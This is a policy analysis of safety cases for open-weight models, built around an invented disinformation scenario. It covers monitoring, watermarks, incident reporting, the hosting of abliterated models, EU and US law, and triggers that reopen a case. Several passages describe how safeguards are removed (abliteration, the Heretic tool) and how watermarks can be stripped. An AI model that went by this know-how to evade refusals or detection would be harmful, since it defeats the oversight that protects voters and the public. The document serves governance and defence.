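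Closed models are easier to monitor, but a promise to monitor them is worth little on its own. Participants said that many organisations do not check whether people break their terms of service, and that it is often unclear what staff should do when they notice something odd. A safety case for a closed model should therefore specify what staff check, how often, and who acts on what they find.

### Misuse seen on closed services

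Tse and colleagues suggest that the developer of an open-weight model watch for abuse on comparable closed services. For example, the operator of a closed chatbot might report that a customer used it to write complaints in forty different voices about a queue at a polling station. Someone may well be doing the same with an open-weight model, so the developer can then check how well modified copies of its own model write such complaints.

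Like OpenAI's reports on influence operations, this signal can show which kinds of misuse occur but not how common they are. Suppose a closed service catches ten influence operations in the year before a comparable open-weight model comes out, and four in the year after. The other six may have stopped, or they may have moved to a model that nobody monitors. The open-weight model's developer could cite this drop as evidence of lower risk when its own release had only moved the misuse elsewhere.

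Operators of closed models also share only part of what they see. Rao and colleagues found that companies have little incentive to publish this information, and that activity logs may contain personal data that the companies cannot legally share without consent.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks a text, image or recording as the work of an AI model. In one common design for text, the software that runs the model secretly divides the vocabulary in two before each word and favours one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text come from the favoured half, compared with perhaps 70% in watermarked text. Anyone who knows how the vocabulary was divided can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

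Short posts contain too few words for this method to work well. A watermarked complaint of 50 words would contain about 35 favoured words, but about one ordinary complaint in 300 would contain at least that many by chance. A platform that checked a million genuine posts of that length a day would wrongly flag about 3,300. The method works much better if investigators already suspect the forty accounts and check their posts together, because 2,000 words of ordinary posts would practically never contain 1,400 favoured words by chance.

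All this assumes the contractor leaves the watermark in place, but when he runs the model himself, he can use software that doesn't add one. In its 2024 report *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Partnership on AI judged that nobody could yet build a text watermark into a language model's weights. Researchers have since proposed ways to do so, but fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove the watermark.

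A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its output. The developer might train its model to give an odd reply to a secret question, then ask a suspicious service that question to learn whether it is running a copy. This works best against a company that rents out a modified copy, because the developer can sign up as a customer. It fails against the contractor, who runs the model on a private machine that the developer can't query. A match also proves only where the copy came from, not how anyone has used it.

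Tse and colleagues think such techniques still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators trace it. In a safety case, the techniques should count only against people who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them.

### Incident reports

Public databases of AI incidents gather reports from many sources, so they might reveal misuse that no single company sees. But Rao and colleagues found that each database uses its own criteria, that no central body receives reports, and that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. Workshop participants added that the records depend heavily on news coverage.

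The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), for example, is an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, based on a press article and summarised by AI. A database compiled this way will have no entry for the polling station if no journalist writes about it. Even if one does, the article may describe fake accounts without mentioning AI, because nobody can tell whether AI wrote the posts.

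Incident records also suit harms with an identifiable victim. Rao and colleagues cite the problem of harm spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them. In the worked example, a false story kept 260 voters at home. These voters might never learn that the story was false, so they would have nothing to report.

A year without reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. Suppose all the developer's signals together would reveal one campaign in ten. If five campaigns used the model in its first year, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the developer heard of none of them. With 95% confidence, a year without reports would rule out only 29 or more campaigns. The developer would also have to justify the one-in-ten figure. With a platform's agreement, it could run harmless test campaigns and count how many its signals detected.

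### Counting modified copies

Some modified copies are publicly visible on hosting sites. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the largest such site, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. All three tags mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration does this by editing the small part of a model that determines whether it refuses a request.

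WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024. A tool called Heretic now automates abliteration. The user types two lines of instructions, and the tool can finish in a few minutes. Anyone writing a safety case for a new open-weight model should therefore assume that a copy without refusals will appear soon after release.

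The count is a poor measure of anything else. It may be too high because one modified model can appear several times in different sizes and file formats, or too low because nobody has to use the tags. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified one model as probably uncensored because its maker had fine-tuned it on three datasets from which someone had deliberately removed safety material. Rao and colleagues report a warning about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. Counting tags carries this risk because tags are very easy to find.

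The number of copies also doesn't show how people use them. It would be the same if someone used one copy to run a large propaganda network and the other 6,499 sat unused, or if hobbyists used them all to write fiction. NPR found only anecdotes about use. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Security researchers also use such models, and police may use them to simulate attacks. None of NPR's examples involved an influence operation.

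Better evidence of use is available when the hosting site also runs the model. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", web pages where people can use a model. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined the most popular Spaces and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The figures describe people who used these particular tools, so they can't be applied to text models. A researcher could run a similar study on an uncensored text model, although a careful propagandist would avoid a public page.

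A developer can make the best use of a hosting site by downloading the most popular modified copies of its own model and running its tests on them. If one of these copies does better than the version the developer made for its worst-case test, the developer did not try hard enough before release. The result would apply only to that copy, but it would measure the copy's ability, which tags cannot do.

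### What a hosting site can remove

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reports. The policy also lets the company remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of its text. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to reduce the risk that others could use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

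In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its maker's tests. Another uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still available. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

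The policy gives Hugging Face a reason to leave most of these models alone, because removing a model's refusals does not prove that someone designed it for attacks. The company's older *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that a host can amplify harm, and describes weighing each case in context and looking for the highest-risk models. On deepfake pornography, its executives have written that "responsibility lies with society as a whole", as quoted in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models in that article, the company removed some but not all of them.

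Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, defends unrestricted models. He compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that these models help security professionals investigate flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). But he points out that a criminal who can remove a model's restrictions himself is a smaller problem than a site that offers unrestricted models to everyone. This distinction matters for the contractor, who downloads models that others have modified.

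A ban on one site may only move the models to another. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models of real people, its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face. Weidmann told NPR he was working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites took abliterated models down. Removal is still worth requesting, but a safety case should not assume that it ends access to a model.

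Political pressure on hosts has so far focused on sexual images. In July 2026, a letter to Hugging Face on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited a finding that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. A host can recognise such a tool by trying it. Recognising a model meant for disinformation would be much harder, because the contractor needs only a general model that writes well and follows his instructions.

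### Who answers for a modified copy

At least four parties may handle an open-weight model before it causes harm: the original developer, whoever modifies it, the site that hosts it and the company that builds a product on it. Partnership on AI, which held a workshop on the subject with GitHub in 2024, assigned measures to each. Developers can screen training data, modifiers can add filters, hosts can moderate models made for abuse, and product makers can detect misuse and let users report it. Partnership on AI also warned that with so many parties involved, it's possible that none will take responsibility.

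The EU's AI Act can move some of the developer's duties to the modifier. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a rough test, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

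Removing safeguards takes far less computing than the one-third threshold. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The attack on filtered biology models that cost roughly $100 ran for 17 hours on two chips. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, it used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/27,000 of the threshold. The rule as worded might still cover someone who greatly increases a model's systemic risk with little computing, but the computing test would not identify them.

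The Act also exempts developers of some open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that charges for the model or limits it to research does not qualify. Exempt developers must still meet the Act's copyright duties and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a leading open-weight model must still evaluate it and report serious incidents.

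In the United States, duties to report AI incidents come mainly from state laws, and in December 2026 only California's is in force. Since January, SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. It also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

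The contractor's campaign would probably not count as an incident in California, where the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. It is more likely to count in the EU, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. In either place, the developer may never learn that the contractor used its model, and so may be unable to report the campaign.

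Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload until it knows about it, and must then act quickly. It is much less clear when a text model that does not refuse requests would count as illegal material.

Suppose an unknown person removes the refusals from a properly documented model and uploads the result under an invented name. The contractor downloads it and runs his campaign from abroad. The original developer has met its duties, and the host deletes the file when someone complains. The modifier used too little computing power to count as a provider, and nobody could find him. The contractor may have broken election law, but the police would have to identify him first. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility in such cases as unsettled.

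A developer can fill part of this gap voluntarily by committing in its safety case to treat any modified copy with more than, say, 10,000 downloads as its own for testing and warnings, whoever made it. This would give platforms and election officials someone to contact without making the developer liable for the contractor's campaign.

### Events that reopen the case

If a developer decides only after bad news arrives whether the news matters, it has every reason to conclude that it does not. The safety case should therefore list the events that reopen it. Participants in CAISI's workshops asked for something similar, in which an organisation records a system's normal performance and sets in advance how large a departure from it prompts a review. For the invented disinformation case, the list might look like this:

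| Event | Claim in doubt | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A modified copy from a hosting site does better than the developer's worst-case version | Content or distribution | The developer, by testing popular copies |
| Accounts run by modified copies reach at least 10% more real people than accounts run by the older model | Distribution | A platform |
| Someone exposes a kind of operation that the case left out | Actors | Journalists, or the operator of a closed model |
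| The older model used for comparison turns out to do much worse with the same tools | Baseline | Outside testers |
| A study finds that people who believe a false story stay at home more often than the developer assumed | Harm | Researchers |

The 10% in the second row is set below the 25% at which the invented model would exceed its limit, because investigating takes time and a platform will see only some of the accounts. An event on the list should reopen the case even if it later proves to be a false alarm, because the list is only meant to show when someone has to check.

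The person who decides should not be responsible for the launch or for sales, and should have the authority to delay the company's next release. The safety case should also set a deadline, such as 30 days, and delay the next release if the developer has not answered the doubt by then. Otherwise, the company could keep the question open indefinitely. Platforms, election officials and outside researchers should be able to report an event directly to the person who decides and receive a written answer.

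The developer also needs a rule for when to stop re-evaluating a released model. Rao and colleagues cite the question of whether to stop once more powerful models are in use. That would be too early for an open-weight model, since the propaganda network CopyCop seems to have chosen a small, old model that was easy to run. A developer could reasonably stop when newer models match its own on ability, cost and hardware requirements, because the old model would then add almost nothing to what a propagandist can do.

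### When the weights cannot come back

Suppose a platform reports, three weeks before an election, that modified copies of a model are running accounts far better than its developer expected. The developer can't withdraw the weights, but it can warn the people most likely to face a disinformation campaign. Election officials could prepare to publish polling-station queue times every half hour, and local newspapers could decide how to check complaints before printing them. A detailed public warning might teach other contractors the method, so the developer should send the details privately first. It should also avoid suggesting that every complaint about a queue is fake, or officials may ignore the real ones.

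The developer can also help platforms find the accounts. It can generate thousands of posts with the modified copies and give them to platforms as examples of the model's patterns, such as recurring phrases or typical mistakes. It can also describe how the software around the model schedules posts and replies, which may be harder for the contractor to disguise than the wording. These detectors will become outdated as people modify the model again, so the developer has to keep supplying new examples. The safety case should name the staff and budget for this work, because by then the company will be busy with its next model.

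Publishing a corrected version of the model would help a company whose customer-service assistant has a flaw, but it would not stop the contractor, who can keep the old version.

Delaying or changing the next release is the only strong measure still entirely under the developer's control. If the accounts survived because the model was good at planning over several weeks, the developer can offer a more capable successor only through its own service until platforms can detect such accounts. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay would cost the developer money without protecting any voters, but it would still give the developer time to run the account trial that the first safety case lacked.
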